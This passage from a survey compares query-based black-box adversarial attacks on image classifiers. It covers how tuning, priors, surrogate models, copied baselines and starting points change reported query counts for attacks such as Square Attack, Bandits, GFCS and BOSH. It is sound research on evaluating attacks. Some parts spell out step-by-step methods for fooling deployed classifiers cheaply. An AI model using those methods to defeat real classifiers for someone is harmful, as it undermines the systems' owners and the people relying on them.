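This stability may not extend to harder problems. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a starting fraction of 0.3 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for targeted l-infinity attacks on ImageNet. The query limit is also a hidden setting, because the attack stretches its schedule to fit. The attack first shrinks its squares after 10 queries when the limit is 10,000, and after 100 when the limit is 100,000. Raising the limit can therefore change the count even for an image on which the attack would have succeeded long before the old limit.

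### Does tuning remove the differences between algorithms?

Moon and colleagues came close to testing whether careful tuning closes the gaps between attacks when they reduced the radius on Inception v3. They searched 27 combinations of settings for NES and 81 for Bandits at each new radius, and left their own attack alone. These are the mean query counts on the images that NES fooled:

| Attack | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.05 |
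|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 3,598 | 2,049 | 1,660 |
| Bandits | 1,052 | 774 | 603 |
| Moon and colleagues' attack | 852 | 537 | 376 |

NES needed about four times as many queries as the paper's attack at every radius. At a radius of 0.01, its success rate was only 48.2%, compared with 72.4% for Bandits and 81.3% for the paper's attack. Bandits needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many queries as the paper's attack, and better settings might close that gap, since the paper's search over settings used coarse steps.

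Tuning can also improve a strong attack. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces the Square Attack's fixed schedule with two small neural networks. One chooses the size of the next square based on the number of queries so far and the share of recent changes that helped, and the other chooses the square's colour. The resulting Meta Square Attack uses large squares for longer on images where they are still working.

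They trained the two networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier and then attacked others. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the new attack lowered accuracy about as much in 500 queries as the hand-designed schedules did in 1,000. The table shows the share of images that an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 still classified correctly under attack at an l-infinity radius of 0.05. Before the attack, the share was 77.3%.

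| Goal | Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Original | 8.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted | Learned | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Targeted | Original | 76.9% | 75.1% | 62.5% | 34.4% |
| Targeted | Learned | 67.1% | 52.0% | 27.8% | 12.1% |

The gain was largest for hard goals and small query budgets. Across 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the learned schedule lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-designed schedules at 500 queries, and by 0.4 points more at 5,000. On Inception v3, the learned schedule did slightly worse than the original in untargeted attacks with 2,500 queries or more.

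A gain of about a factor of two from tuning is much smaller than the gap between NES and the Square Attack on Inception v3, where mean query counts differ by a factor of 8 and medians by a factor of 37. Good tuning could plausibly reverse the order of two attacks with similar query counts, but it is unlikely to make an old gradient estimator like NES competitive with a random search method like the Square Attack.

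#### Automatic tuning of a decision-based attack

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, aimed to build a decision-based attack that works consistently across networks. Their attack, DACES, refines a population of candidate perturbations over many generations. They used automated algorithm configuration, a program that searches for good settings, to tune DACES but left the competing attacks at their published settings.

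Each attack ran for 30,000 queries on 200 images per network. Its score is the sum of the l2 distances over the run, so lower is better. The table gives some of the scores in thousands. CGBA searches along a semicircle between the original image and the decision boundary.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 21 |
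| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 6 |
| CGBA | 378 | 79 | 103 | 25 |

Automatic tuning didn't produce one attack that was best everywhere. DACES had the best average over the seven ImageNet networks, but CGBA beat it on VGG-16 and on the attention-based ViT. On the CIFAR-100 version of ResNet-50, HopSkipJump scored almost four times better than DACES without being tuned for this test. Only DACES was tuned by the search, so its advantage over the other attacks could come from a better algorithm or from better settings.

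### The cost of tuning

Papers usually report the query count of a tuned attack without the queries that the tuning took. An attacker who tunes on the target with T queries and then attacks N images really uses, per image,

**Q + T/N**

Suppose an attacker tries the 27 combinations from the Bandits sweep on 100 images each. Bandits averaged about 1,490 queries per image in Moon and colleagues' test on Inception v3, with failures counted as 10,000 queries. At that rate, the sweep would take about 4 million queries, and bad settings would raise the total. If the attacker then attacked 1,000 images, tuning would add about 4,000 queries per image, almost three times as many as the attack itself. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, the sweep would cost about $9,600.

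Andriushchenko and colleagues say that even a rough search over the Square Attack's one setting would take too many queries on a black-box target. An attack that is stable across settings is therefore more useful than its query count suggests. In one experiment, on a handwritten-digit classifier, they did run such a search for SimBA and Bandits but kept the Square Attack at its usual value, and it still did better than both.

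The number of tuning queries the target receives depends on where the attack is tuned as well as how long tuning takes. *Learning Sampling Policy for Faster Derivative Free Optimization* (2021) trained its attack on 50 images that the target classified correctly and tested it on 50 others. With 20 directions per step and 200 steps per image, one pass through the training images would take at least 200,000 queries. Yatsura and colleagues instead trained their schedule on a model that an attacker could easily build, so the target received no tuning queries. The schedule also worked on networks and datasets not used in training.

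When an experimenter tunes an attack's settings on the target itself, the reported query count applies only to an attacker who has already done the tuning, or who attacks so many images that tuning adds a negligible number of queries per image.

### One baseline, several counts

Papers compare new attacks with older ones, but an older attack's reported query count depends on who ran it. Several papers report counts for Bandits, for example. The results below are all for untargeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues quote the l2 figures from the original Bandits paper beside their own, and Moon and colleagues quote its l-infinity figures. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

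| Network | Norm and radius | Who ran it | Success rate | Mean, successes only | Mean, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | l2, 5 | Original Bandits paper | 90.3% | 993 | 1,870 |
| ResNet-50 | l2, 5 | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 93.2% | 939 | 1,560 |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 0.05 | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 98.6% | 727 | 860 |
| Inception v3 | l-infinity, 0.05 | Original Bandits paper | 95.4% | 1,117 | 1,530 |
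| Inception v3 | l-infinity, 0.05 | Moon and colleagues | 94.9% | 1,030 | 1,490 |
| Inception v3 | l-infinity, 0.05 | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 96.6% | 957 | 1,260 |
| Inception v3 | l-infinity, 0.01 | Moon and colleagues | 72.4% | 2,318 | 4,440 |

The largest gaps in query count come from changing the norm or radius that limits the perturbation. On ResNet-50, switching from the l2 radius to the l-infinity radius nearly halves the mean query count over all images. On Inception v3, reducing the l-infinity radius from 0.05 to 0.01 triples the mean, even though Moon and colleagues retuned the attack for the smaller radius.

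The query limit can be just as misleading. The PPBA paper reports a mean of 409 queries for Bandits on ResNet-50, much lower than the 727 in the table, but it used a lower limit of 2,000 queries. Many attacks that would have succeeded with more queries were probably counted as failures.

The two l2 rows for ResNet-50 have the same radius and limit, and the difference between them probably comes mostly from a bug. The network takes standardised images, with pixel values shifted and rescaled to match its training data. The Bandits code skipped this step when choosing which images to attack, so it selected images that the network classified correctly from wrongly scaled input. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the bug before running the code. Their mean over all images on ResNet-50 was about a sixth lower than the published one, and their l-infinity failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0% instead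 of the published 8.4%.

Differences in tuning and code together explain the remaining gap between the three Inception v3 results at a radius of 0.05. Moon and colleagues asked the Bandits team for their latest settings, while Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a different version of the network with the settings in the published code. The highest of the three means over all images is only about 21% above the lowest, which is too little to affect a comparison with the Square Attack but more than enough to affect one between two attacks of similar strength.

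Papers can disagree about which decision-based attack performs better. In Brunner and colleagues' targeted test, the Opt Attack succeeded on 7% of images within 15,000 queries, against 33% for the Boundary Attack. The paper that introduced the Opt Attack had reported the opposite order. Brunner and colleagues ran the Opt Attack with its published code and recommended settings, but chose the Boundary Attack's settings themselves. Other baselines reproduce well. Brunner and colleagues measured a median of 2.48 million queries for the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, close to the published 2.7 million.

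A shared benchmark reduces these problems, but someone still has to choose its settings. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues start the Square Attack with a fraction of 0.05 for both norms, both goals and both datasets. The original paper also used 0.05 for untargeted l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, but it used 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for targeted l-infinity attacks on ImageNet. Some of the benchmark's results may therefore understate the Square Attack's performance.

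#### Copied baselines

Papers often copy baseline numbers because rerunning every baseline takes a lot of compute. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, introduced an attack that paints thin rectangles over a small part of the image. They say their main comparison combines their own results with baseline numbers from an earlier paper on an attack called IMPACT, and that these are "not fully matched reruns". They also ran some of the baselines themselves, so readers can see how much the copying matters.

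The baseline Patch-RS searches at random for one adversarial patch. For ViT-B/16, with a patch covering 2% of the image and a limit of 10,000 queries, Gupta and colleagues copied a mean of 1,524 queries for Patch-RS but measured 2,915 when they ran it themselves, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. STROKE's mean was 1,131, so Patch-RS needed either 1.3 or 2.6 times as many queries, depending on which figure is used. On ResNet-50 the copied and new figures for Patch-RS were much closer, at 1,408 and 1,557. For IMPACT on ResNet-50, the copied mean was 1,044 queries and the new one was 839, which removes most of the gap with STROKE's 796.

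STROKE's own settings have a larger effect than that. On ResNet-50, it needed 796 queries with rectangles of 24 by 2 pixels and 1,485 with squares of 6 by 6. With the squares, it would have ranked last of the three attacks in the comparison with the copied baselines.

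## Assumptions built into the attack before the first query

STROKE's rectangle size is adjustable, but the attack always paints rectangles, which builds in an assumption about which changes fool an image classifier. Such assumptions can affect query counts far more than tuning does. In one comparison described below, the Square Attack averaged 2,317 queries without surrogate models and 117 with four, against the same target.

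Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved in *Prior Convictions* that attacks that estimate gradients have little room to improve without a prior, meaning some advance knowledge about the gradient. The NES estimate is almost the same as the least-squares estimate, which is the most accurate one available if the gradient could point anywhere. With n random probes in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between the NES estimate and the gradient is therefore limited to about n/d.

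### What a correct assumption saves

Suppose a colour image has 224 by 224 pixels, and the gradient has the same value across every 8 by 8 block of pixels in each colour. It then has only 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 separate values instead of 150,528. The attacker can draw random probes on the small grid and enlarge them, copying each value across its block. All the probes now lie in the space that contains the gradient, so the small dimension k = 2,352 replaces d:

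**average cos² = n/k**

With 100 probes, the cosine is about 0.21 instead of 0.026. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes 588 probes instead of about 37,600. The attacker needs 64 times fewer probes for any given alignment because d/k = 64.

Real gradients vary within blocks, so the assumption is only partly true. Let a² be the share of the gradient's squared length that remains after averaging over each block. The probes can detect only that share, so the formula becomes

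**average cos² = a² · n/k**

and the saving in probes falls from d/k to a²·d/k. The cosine also can't exceed a, however many queries the attacker uses.

| Share a² | Cosine with 100 probes | Saving in probes | Highest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 64 times | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 32 times | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 6.4 times | 0.32 |
| 1/64 | 0.026 | none | 0.125 |
| 0.005 | 0.015 | needs 3 times more | 0.07 |

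On average, 2,352 dimensions chosen at random would capture a share of 1/64, so a prior is worth using only if it captures more.

The upper limit on the cosine matters most when the radius is tight. By the flat-boundary estimate used earlier for ResNet-50, a typical image needs a cosine of about 0.17 under an l2 radius of 5, but only 0.043 under an l-infinity radius of 0.05. An attack confined to blocks with a² = 1/64 would fail on that image under the l2 radius, even with unlimited queries, but would succeed under the l-infinity radius.

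### Neighbouring pixels and consecutive steps

Bandits assumes that the gradient changes little between neighbouring pixels and between consecutive steps of the attack. It keeps a running guess v of the direction in which F, the score the attack tries to lower, falls fastest. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random pattern u on a coarse grid and enlarge it, so that each tile of pixels shares one value.
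2. Query the image moved slightly along v + δu, and again along v − δu, where δ is a small number.
3. Shift v towards whichever of the two lowered F more.
4. Move the image along v.

The tile prior changes how the attack draws its probes in step 1. The time prior makes Bandits carry v over to the next iteration after step 4, whereas NES starts each gradient estimate from scratch. Each Bandits iteration takes two queries, compared with 100 for NES in the same paper's l-infinity tests.

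Ilyas and colleagues checked both assumptions on ImageNet. Gradients at consecutive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Averaging the gradient over tiles also left it fairly well aligned with the original, even with large tiles.

They then attacked 10,000 images on Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The means below count each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | l-infinity success rate | l-infinity mean, all images | l2 success rate | l2 mean, all images |
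|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, no prior | 77.8% | 3,570 | 65.6% | 5,370 |
| Bandits, time prior only | 88.4% | 2,730 | 69.6% | 4,910 |
| Bandits, both priors | 95.4% | 1,530 | 84.5% | 3,120 |

On the images where NES succeeded, the mean query count for l-infinity attacks fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with the time prior, and to 703 with the time prior and tiles. For l2 attacks it fell from 2,938 to 2,421 and then 999, so most of the l2 gain came from adding tiles. Ilyas and colleagues didn't test tiles without the time prior, so it is unclear how much tiles alone would help.

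The tiles were 6 pixels wide, which reduces the number of unknown values by a factor of 36, but adding them reduced the mean query count on these images by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.4. This is probably partly because the gradient varies within tiles. The attack also has to move the image in many small steps, and each step uses queries even when the guess is good.

A coarse grid also helps label-only attacks. Xu and colleagues ran ARS-OPT with probes from a 56 by 56 by 3 grid. This lowered the mean l2 distance in untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries from 7.21 to 3.99 on the Swin Transformer and from 9.30 to 3.92 on Inception-v4.

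### Low frequencies

The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture to fine ripples between neighbouring pixels. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) proposed searching only among the slow waves, because directions that fool the model may be much denser there. Adding this assumption to SimBA changes only the directions it tries, which become slow waves instead of single pixel values.

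An experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) suggests that the gain doesn't come simply from searching fewer dimensions. It compared perturbations built from the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and the low ones always had the highest success rate. This fits the formula above, since a random set of frequencies captures only its proportional share of the gradient. The experiment measured success rates, including for images transferred from other models, so it doesn't show how many queries the prior saves.

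The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. According to the paper, this is because such small images lack the range of frequencies found in larger ones.

Brunner and colleagues added a low-frequency prior to the Boundary Attack by changing its random sideways step. Instead of drawing independent noise for every pixel, they drew Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer graphics artists use for textures. They also tested a mask, which makes the sideways step larger where the current image differs most from the original, and a bias towards a surrogate's gradient. These are the success rates for targeted attacks on Inception v3:

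| Priors | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| Surrogate gradient | 19% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 44% |
| Low frequency | 31% | 57% |
| Low frequency and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

Low-frequency noise helped most on its own, and adding the mask cut the median query count from 10,826 to 5,485. The surrogate added little, probably because it was a poor match for the target. When Brunner and colleagues used the surrogate for a pure transfer attack, only 9% of images fooled the target.

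Fixed directions that work better than cosine waves seem hard to find. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, collected gradients from many images and extracted the directions that best reproduce them. SimBA did much better with these directions than with single pixels, but no better than with cosine waves. Lord and colleagues concluded that cosine waves are about as good as a fixed set of directions can be. Their attack needed far fewer queries because it uses a surrogate to calculate new directions for each image.

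### Surrogate gradients

A surrogate is useful because networks trained on the same task tend to have similar gradients. The squared cosine of a gradient estimate is the sum of one term for each perpendicular probe. If one of the probes is the surrogate's gradient, and its cosine with the target's gradient is c, the average becomes

**average cos² = c² + (1 − c²) · n/d**

where n is now the number of random probes in addition to the surrogate's. Even a weak match is valuable. At c = 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is worth about as much as 1,500 random probes on a 224 by 224 image. At c = 0.3, it is worth about 13,500.

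In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) replaced the random directions an attack draws with directions computed from surrogate models. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), multiplies each of the surrogate's class scores by a random weight between −1 and 1 and uses the gradient of the sum as the direction. These directions change the target's scores much more than random noise does. With a VGG-19 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target, the outputs were about ten times as far apart as with random noise.

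ODS also shrinks the search space. Lord and colleagues point out that the gradients of the 1,000 ImageNet class scores span at most 1,000 dimensions, while an Inception v3 input image has 268,203 values.

Tashiro and colleagues added ODS to RGF, a gradient estimator similar to NES, and compared the result with the Square Attack on a ResNet-50 target. ODS-RGF had four surrogate models, while the Square Attack had none. The mean query counts cover successful attacks only.

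| Norm and goal | Square Attack | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| l2, untargeted | 647 | 144 |
| l2, targeted | 11,647 | 1,285 |
| l-infinity, untargeted | 60 | 78 |
| l-infinity, targeted | 2,317 | 1,242 |

The surrogates gave a large advantage under l2, but in untargeted l-infinity attacks the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed fewer queries. ODS-RGF's advantage in the last row depends on how failures are counted. It failed on 2.3% of images within the limit of 60,000 queries. Counting each failure as 60,000 queries raises its mean to about 2,600, above the Square Attack's 2,317.

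Suya and colleagues objected that this comparison gave surrogates to only one of the two attacks. They repeated the targeted l-infinity test with a simple combined attack called Hybrid-Square, which builds adversarial images on the four surrogates, tries them on the target, and runs the Square Attack only on those that fail to transfer. Hybrid-Square succeeded on every image with a mean of 117 queries. If the images that failed to transfer needed the Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries each, about 95% of the images must have transferred. In that case, the mean mostly reflects how well adversarial images transfer from the surrogates, not how well the Square Attack searches.

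#### A simple surrogate attack

The attack by Lord and colleagues, GFCS, is a version of SimBA that takes its directions from surrogates:

1. Calculate the gradient on a randomly chosen surrogate at the current image.
2. Query the target after a step along that gradient and, if that doesn't help, after a step the other way. Keep the first step that improves the target's scores.
3. If neither step helps, try the remaining surrogates. Once every surrogate has failed, try ODS directions until one works.
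4. After any successful step, go back to the surrogates' own gradients.

With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, GFCS needed a median of 4 queries on ResNet-50, 6 on VGG-16 and 18 on Inception v3, and it succeeded on at least 98.6% of images. But the l2 radius was 12.3 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and about 16.4 for Inception v3, much larger than the usual 5.

Without the fallback in step 3, the success rate with one surrogate fell to 75.9% on ResNet-50, 58.6% on VGG-16 and 38.3% on Inception v3. With four surrogates and no fallback, it was between 80% and 99%. The surrogate's gradient works almost immediately on most images, but an attack that uses only that gradient gets stuck on the others.

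Lord and colleagues also found that settings explained much of the difference between earlier surrogate attacks. With its default settings, P-RGF, an older method that biases its random probes towards a surrogate's gradient, needed a median of 62 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 33 for ODS-RGF. With ODS-RGF's settings, P-RGF needed 16.

Attacks that use surrogate models also ranked first in BlackboxBench. Zheng and colleagues placed MCG first among score-based attacks and CISA first among decision-based attacks, although the Square Attack matched MCG at the smallest l-infinity radius.

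### When the surrogate doesn't match the target

PARS-OPT is ARS-OPT with surrogates. It adds each surrogate's gradient to the set of probes and measures the size of the slope along it, not just the sign, so it can give good surrogates more weight than bad ones. Prior-OPT, an earlier attack, uses surrogates but not momentum. The table shows roughly how many queries each untargeted attack needs to reach a mean l2 distance of 12.3 on the Swin Transformer, interpolated from the results of Xu and colleagues.

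| Surrogates | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 (Sign-OPT) | 6,300 (ARS-OPT) |
| ResNet-50 | 7,300 (Prior-OPT) | 4,200 (PARS-OPT) |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 3,200 (Prior-OPT) | 2,100 (PARS-OPT) |

A surrogate can help even when its architecture differs from the target's. After 10,000 queries against CLIP, an image model that uses attention, ARS-OPT without a surrogate reached a mean distance of 24.02. PARS-OPT reached 11.55 with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 10.61 with ConViT, which uses attention. Zheng and colleagues also found that architecture predicts transfer poorly. Adversarial images from ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, transferred well to Swin Transformers, which use attention. Comparing the perturbations that fool the two models predicted transfer better.

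A surrogate can make an attack worse. In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, the coarse-grid version of ARS-OPT reached a mean distance of 3.79 after 20,000 queries. Adding ResNet-50 as a surrogate raised the distance to 4.30, and adding ConViT too raised it to 4.80. This may be because PARS-OPT uses extra queries to measure the slope along each surrogate's gradient, and these are wasted if the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction.

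Brunner and colleagues warn about the same problem in their biased Boundary Attack, where a setting controls how strongly the sideways step is biased towards the surrogate's gradient. If that gradient doesn't transfer to the target model and the setting is high, the attack is biased in a useless direction and slows down.

#### Training method and training data

Adversarial training can cause a mismatch between surrogate and target even when they share an architecture. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer better between models trained the same way. Xu and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate when attacking defended ImageNet models. In a 2018 competition against defended models, Brunner and colleagues used a pair of surrogates that included an adversarially trained network. With 1,000 queries per image, the pair reduced their attack's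 median l2 distance from 15.1 to 9.5, a much larger improvement than they got from an ordinary surrogate on undefended Inception v3.

To test a mismatch in training data, Tashiro and colleagues trained five small surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that didn't overlap with the classes used in the attack. The table gives the median l2 distance of the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries.

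| Source of random directions | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| Surrogates trained on other classes | 0.98 | 8.39 |
| Surrogates trained on full ImageNet | 0.57 | 3.76 |

Surrogates trained on ImageNet classes other than the target's kept most of the advantage. Networks with random weights didn't produce varied outputs on the target, so the surrogate has to have learned something relevant. An attacker facing a private medical classifier might not have data as similar to the target's as those other ImageNet classes were. Suya and colleagues found no published attack designed for attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this the most realistic case.

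### Does a prior belong to the attack or the model?

A prior is part of what the attacker knows, and it can change the query count by a factor of 20 on the same model, as it did with Hybrid-Square. Suya and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. The query count also leaves out the work of getting that knowledge. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks with priors need either extra training or a surrogate whose adversarial images transfer. In the extreme case, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies, the attacker builds the adversarial image entirely on surrogates, without querying the target.

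A prior helps only if the model has the property it assumes. Tiles help because the model's gradient is smooth, and a surrogate helps because the model resembles other models. Lord and colleagues treat GFCS's low query counts mainly as evidence that networks have learned similar functions, since the attack relies entirely on gradients from other networks.

In the formulas above, the attacker's choice of tile grid size sets the largest possible saving, d/k. The model and the image determine a², the share of that saving the attacker gets. A low count with tiles is therefore evidence about the model, and any attacker can use tiles without making extra queries.

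Surrogates are different because c depends on both the surrogate and the target. If someone published a close copy of a private classifier, c would rise and the query count would fall sharply, even though the classifier had not changed. A count from a surrogate attack therefore partly measures how similar the target is to models that attackers already have.

If a prior saved the same proportion of queries on every model, comparisons between models would survive. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES and Bandits on three networks, and these are the means over all images, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries:

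| Network | l-infinity: NES | Bandits | Saving | l2: NES | Bandits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3,570 | 1,530 | 2.3 times | 5,370 | 3,120 | 1.7 times |
| ResNet-50 | 2,290 | 1,040 | 2.2 times | 2,980 | 1,870 | 1.6 times |
| VGG-16 | 1,730 | 1,180 | 1.5 times | 2,260 | 2,210 | none |

The saving was similar on Inception v3 and ResNet-50 but much smaller on VGG-16, where Bandits failed on more images than NES under l2 (17.2% against 11.6%). The difference may come from the experiment rather than from VGG-16 itself, because Ilyas and colleagues tuned both attacks on Inception v3 and reused those settings, and the image-scaling bug mentioned earlier also affected the Bandits results on VGG-16.

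The effect of a surrogate depends on both the surrogate and the target. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, every attack that Lord and colleagues completed on both networks needed fewer queries on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. NES, which uses no surrogate, needed more on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is probably easier to attack with this surrogate because it is a smaller version of ResNet-152. GFCS's median of 4 queries therefore applies to attackers who have a similar network, and an attacker without one would need many more.

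## Starting points and random seeds

Two runs of an attack with the same target model, algorithm, settings and prior can need very different numbers of queries if the image, the starting point or the seed differs.

Some images lie further from the decision boundary than others, and an attacker who needs to fool the model on one particular image can't change that. The attack's designer chooses a rule for the starting point, such as random noise or a striped pattern, and an attacker can try several starts and keep the best. If the rule is random, the seed also determines the starting point. An attacker can draw a new seed but can't recover the queries used in the old run.

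To separate chance from the image, an experimenter can run the attack on every image many times with new seeds. Let m(x) be the mean query count for image x over all its runs, and v(x) the variance over those runs. Then

**variance of the count = variance of m(x) between images + average of v(x)**

The variance of m(x) measures how much the images differ, and the average of v(x) measures how much chance matters on a single image. Most experiments run the attack once per image, which gives only the sum of the two.

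### Why decision-based attacks depend on the start

A decision-based attack moves its image along the decision boundary in small steps and settles at a nearby local minimum, a point closer to the original image than the boundary points around it. Another part of the boundary may be closer still, but to reach it the attack would first have to move farther from the original.

A decision-based attack moves along the decision boundary, taking only steps that bring it closer to the original image. It can end at a local minimum near where it started, even if a distant part of the boundary is much closer to the original image. A white-box or score-based attack starts at or near the original image and moves toward the boundary.

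Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of the starting point on one image from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They ran Sign-OPT and the Carlini-Wagner white-box attack from about 400 random starts each. The white-box attack always ended at an l2 distance between 1.41 and 1.47, while Sign-OPT ended anywhere from 1.36 to 1.55. They attribute the wider spread to Sign-OPT being confined to the boundary, whereas the white-box attack can also move through the regions on either side.

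At a radius of 1.45, some Sign-OPT runs on this image would succeed and others would fail. The best Sign-OPT run found a smaller perturbation than any white-box run did.

The spread was far wider for a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Sign-OPT's final distance on one MNIST image ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on where it started. Each tree compares single pixel values with fixed thresholds, so the boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners. Xiao and colleagues plotted a slice of it and found many local minima. If success required a distance of at most 1, the starting point alone would decide whether the attack succeeded on this image.

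### Running many starts and pruning them

The obvious remedy is to run the attack from many starts and keep the best result, but every run costs queries. BOSH, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, abandons unpromising runs early:

1. Draw a pool of random starting directions, 30 in most of the tests.
2. Run the attack on each for a fixed interval.
3. Discard the half with the largest distances.
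4. Replace some of them with new directions that resemble the best fifth of all the results so far and differ from the rest.
5. Lengthen the interval and repeat.

They compared this with plain restarts on 100 MNIST images, using Sign-OPT against a small convolutional network. Each query count includes the queries from all the starts for one image.

| Method | Starts | Mean l2 distance | Images within a radius of 1 | Queries per image |
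|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 1.07 | 49% | 25,456 |
| Plain restarts | 30 | 0.98 | 57% | 771,283 |
| Plain restarts | 100 | 0.91 | 65% | 2,567,382 |
| Pruning without new directions | 30 | 0.99 | 55% | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 67% | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 71% | 829,865 |

BOSH with 30 starts reached the same distance as 100 plain restarts, using about a tenth of the queries. Pruning alone reached nearly the same distance as 30 plain restarts, using about a fifth of the queries. Adding new directions then reduced the distance from 0.99 to 0.91, and the best final direction was usually one of those added.

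BOSH used a tenth as many queries as 100 restarts, but ten times as many as a single run. For each image brought within a radius of 1, the single run used about 52,000 queries and BOSH about 376,000, though both would need fewer if the attacker stopped on reaching that radius. Pooling starts is therefore a good way to estimate the distance to the boundary, but an inefficient way to fool as many images as possible.

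Pooling helped more on tree ensembles, as expected from their many local minima. It reduced the Opt Attack's mean distance by 24% on MNIST and by 39% on HIGGS, a dataset of particle-physics measurements, compared with 15% for Sign-OPT on the MNIST network.

Pooling starts also removed the gap in mean distance between Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, and Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. On the MNIST network, Sign-OPT's mean distance was 1.07 from single starts and Carlini and Wagner's was 0.96, and both fell to 0.91 with pools of starts. On CIFAR-10, they fell from 0.14 and 0.12 to 0.10. The two attacks use very different information, so this close agreement probably means that the distances depend mainly on the model and the images.

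Other attacks did not match Sign-OPT, even with a pool of starting points. With 30 starts, the Boundary Attack reduced the mean distance only to 0.99 on the MNIST network and used 1.67 million queries per image, more than six times as many as Sign-OPT with the same number of starts.

### Choosing among several starting images

Comparing starting points before running the attack takes fewer queries than running it from each one. A targeted decision-based attack normally begins with one random picture of the target class. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) instead took several such pictures, found the boundary point on the line between each picture and the original, and started from the boundary point nearest the original.

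When Reza and colleagues used one picture, the starting distance was about 85 in l2 and finding the boundary took about 20 queries. Using 50 pictures cut the starting distance by more than 30 and added only about 110 queries. Both versions of their attack then converged faster, even counting the extra queries.

Fifty separate searches at 20 queries each would have taken 1,000 queries, so the method must reject most pictures more cheaply. It could do so by querying each new line once at the best distance so far, since a picture whose line has not crossed the boundary by then can't be an improvement. If the pictures come in random order, the k-th is the best so far with probability 1/k. Among 50 pictures, the expected number of improvements after the first is

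**1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 3.5**

Each improvement needs a search of about 20 queries. Together, the searches use about 70 queries, and the 49 single checks bring the total to about 119, close to the measured figure.

In the same paper's targeted test on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump started from one random picture and still had a median distance of 64 after 1,000 queries. Choosing among 50 pictures reaches a distance below about 55 in roughly 130 queries. But the attacker needs 50 pictures of the target class, which may be hard to find for a private classifier.

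### Designing the start

Untargeted attacks leave more freedom in choosing the start. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measured how far the boundary of ResNet-50 lies from the original image along different starting directions. These are the mean distances:

| Starting direction | l-infinity distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
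| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| Picture from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| RayS: every value raised equally | 0.518 | 147.8 |
| Random coloured square | 0.091 | 35.1 |
| Frequency-based pattern | 0.078 | 28.9 |

Under l-infinity, the frequency-based pattern gives a starting point more than six times closer to the original image than RayS does, and it needs neither queries nor a surrogate model. The attacker divides the original image into small blocks and writes each block as a sum of waves. For each wave, they measure how much its strength varies from block to block, draw random strengths with the same variation, and convert these back into an image. The starting direction is the sign of the change to each pixel value, which gives patches of equal sign instead of fine noise.

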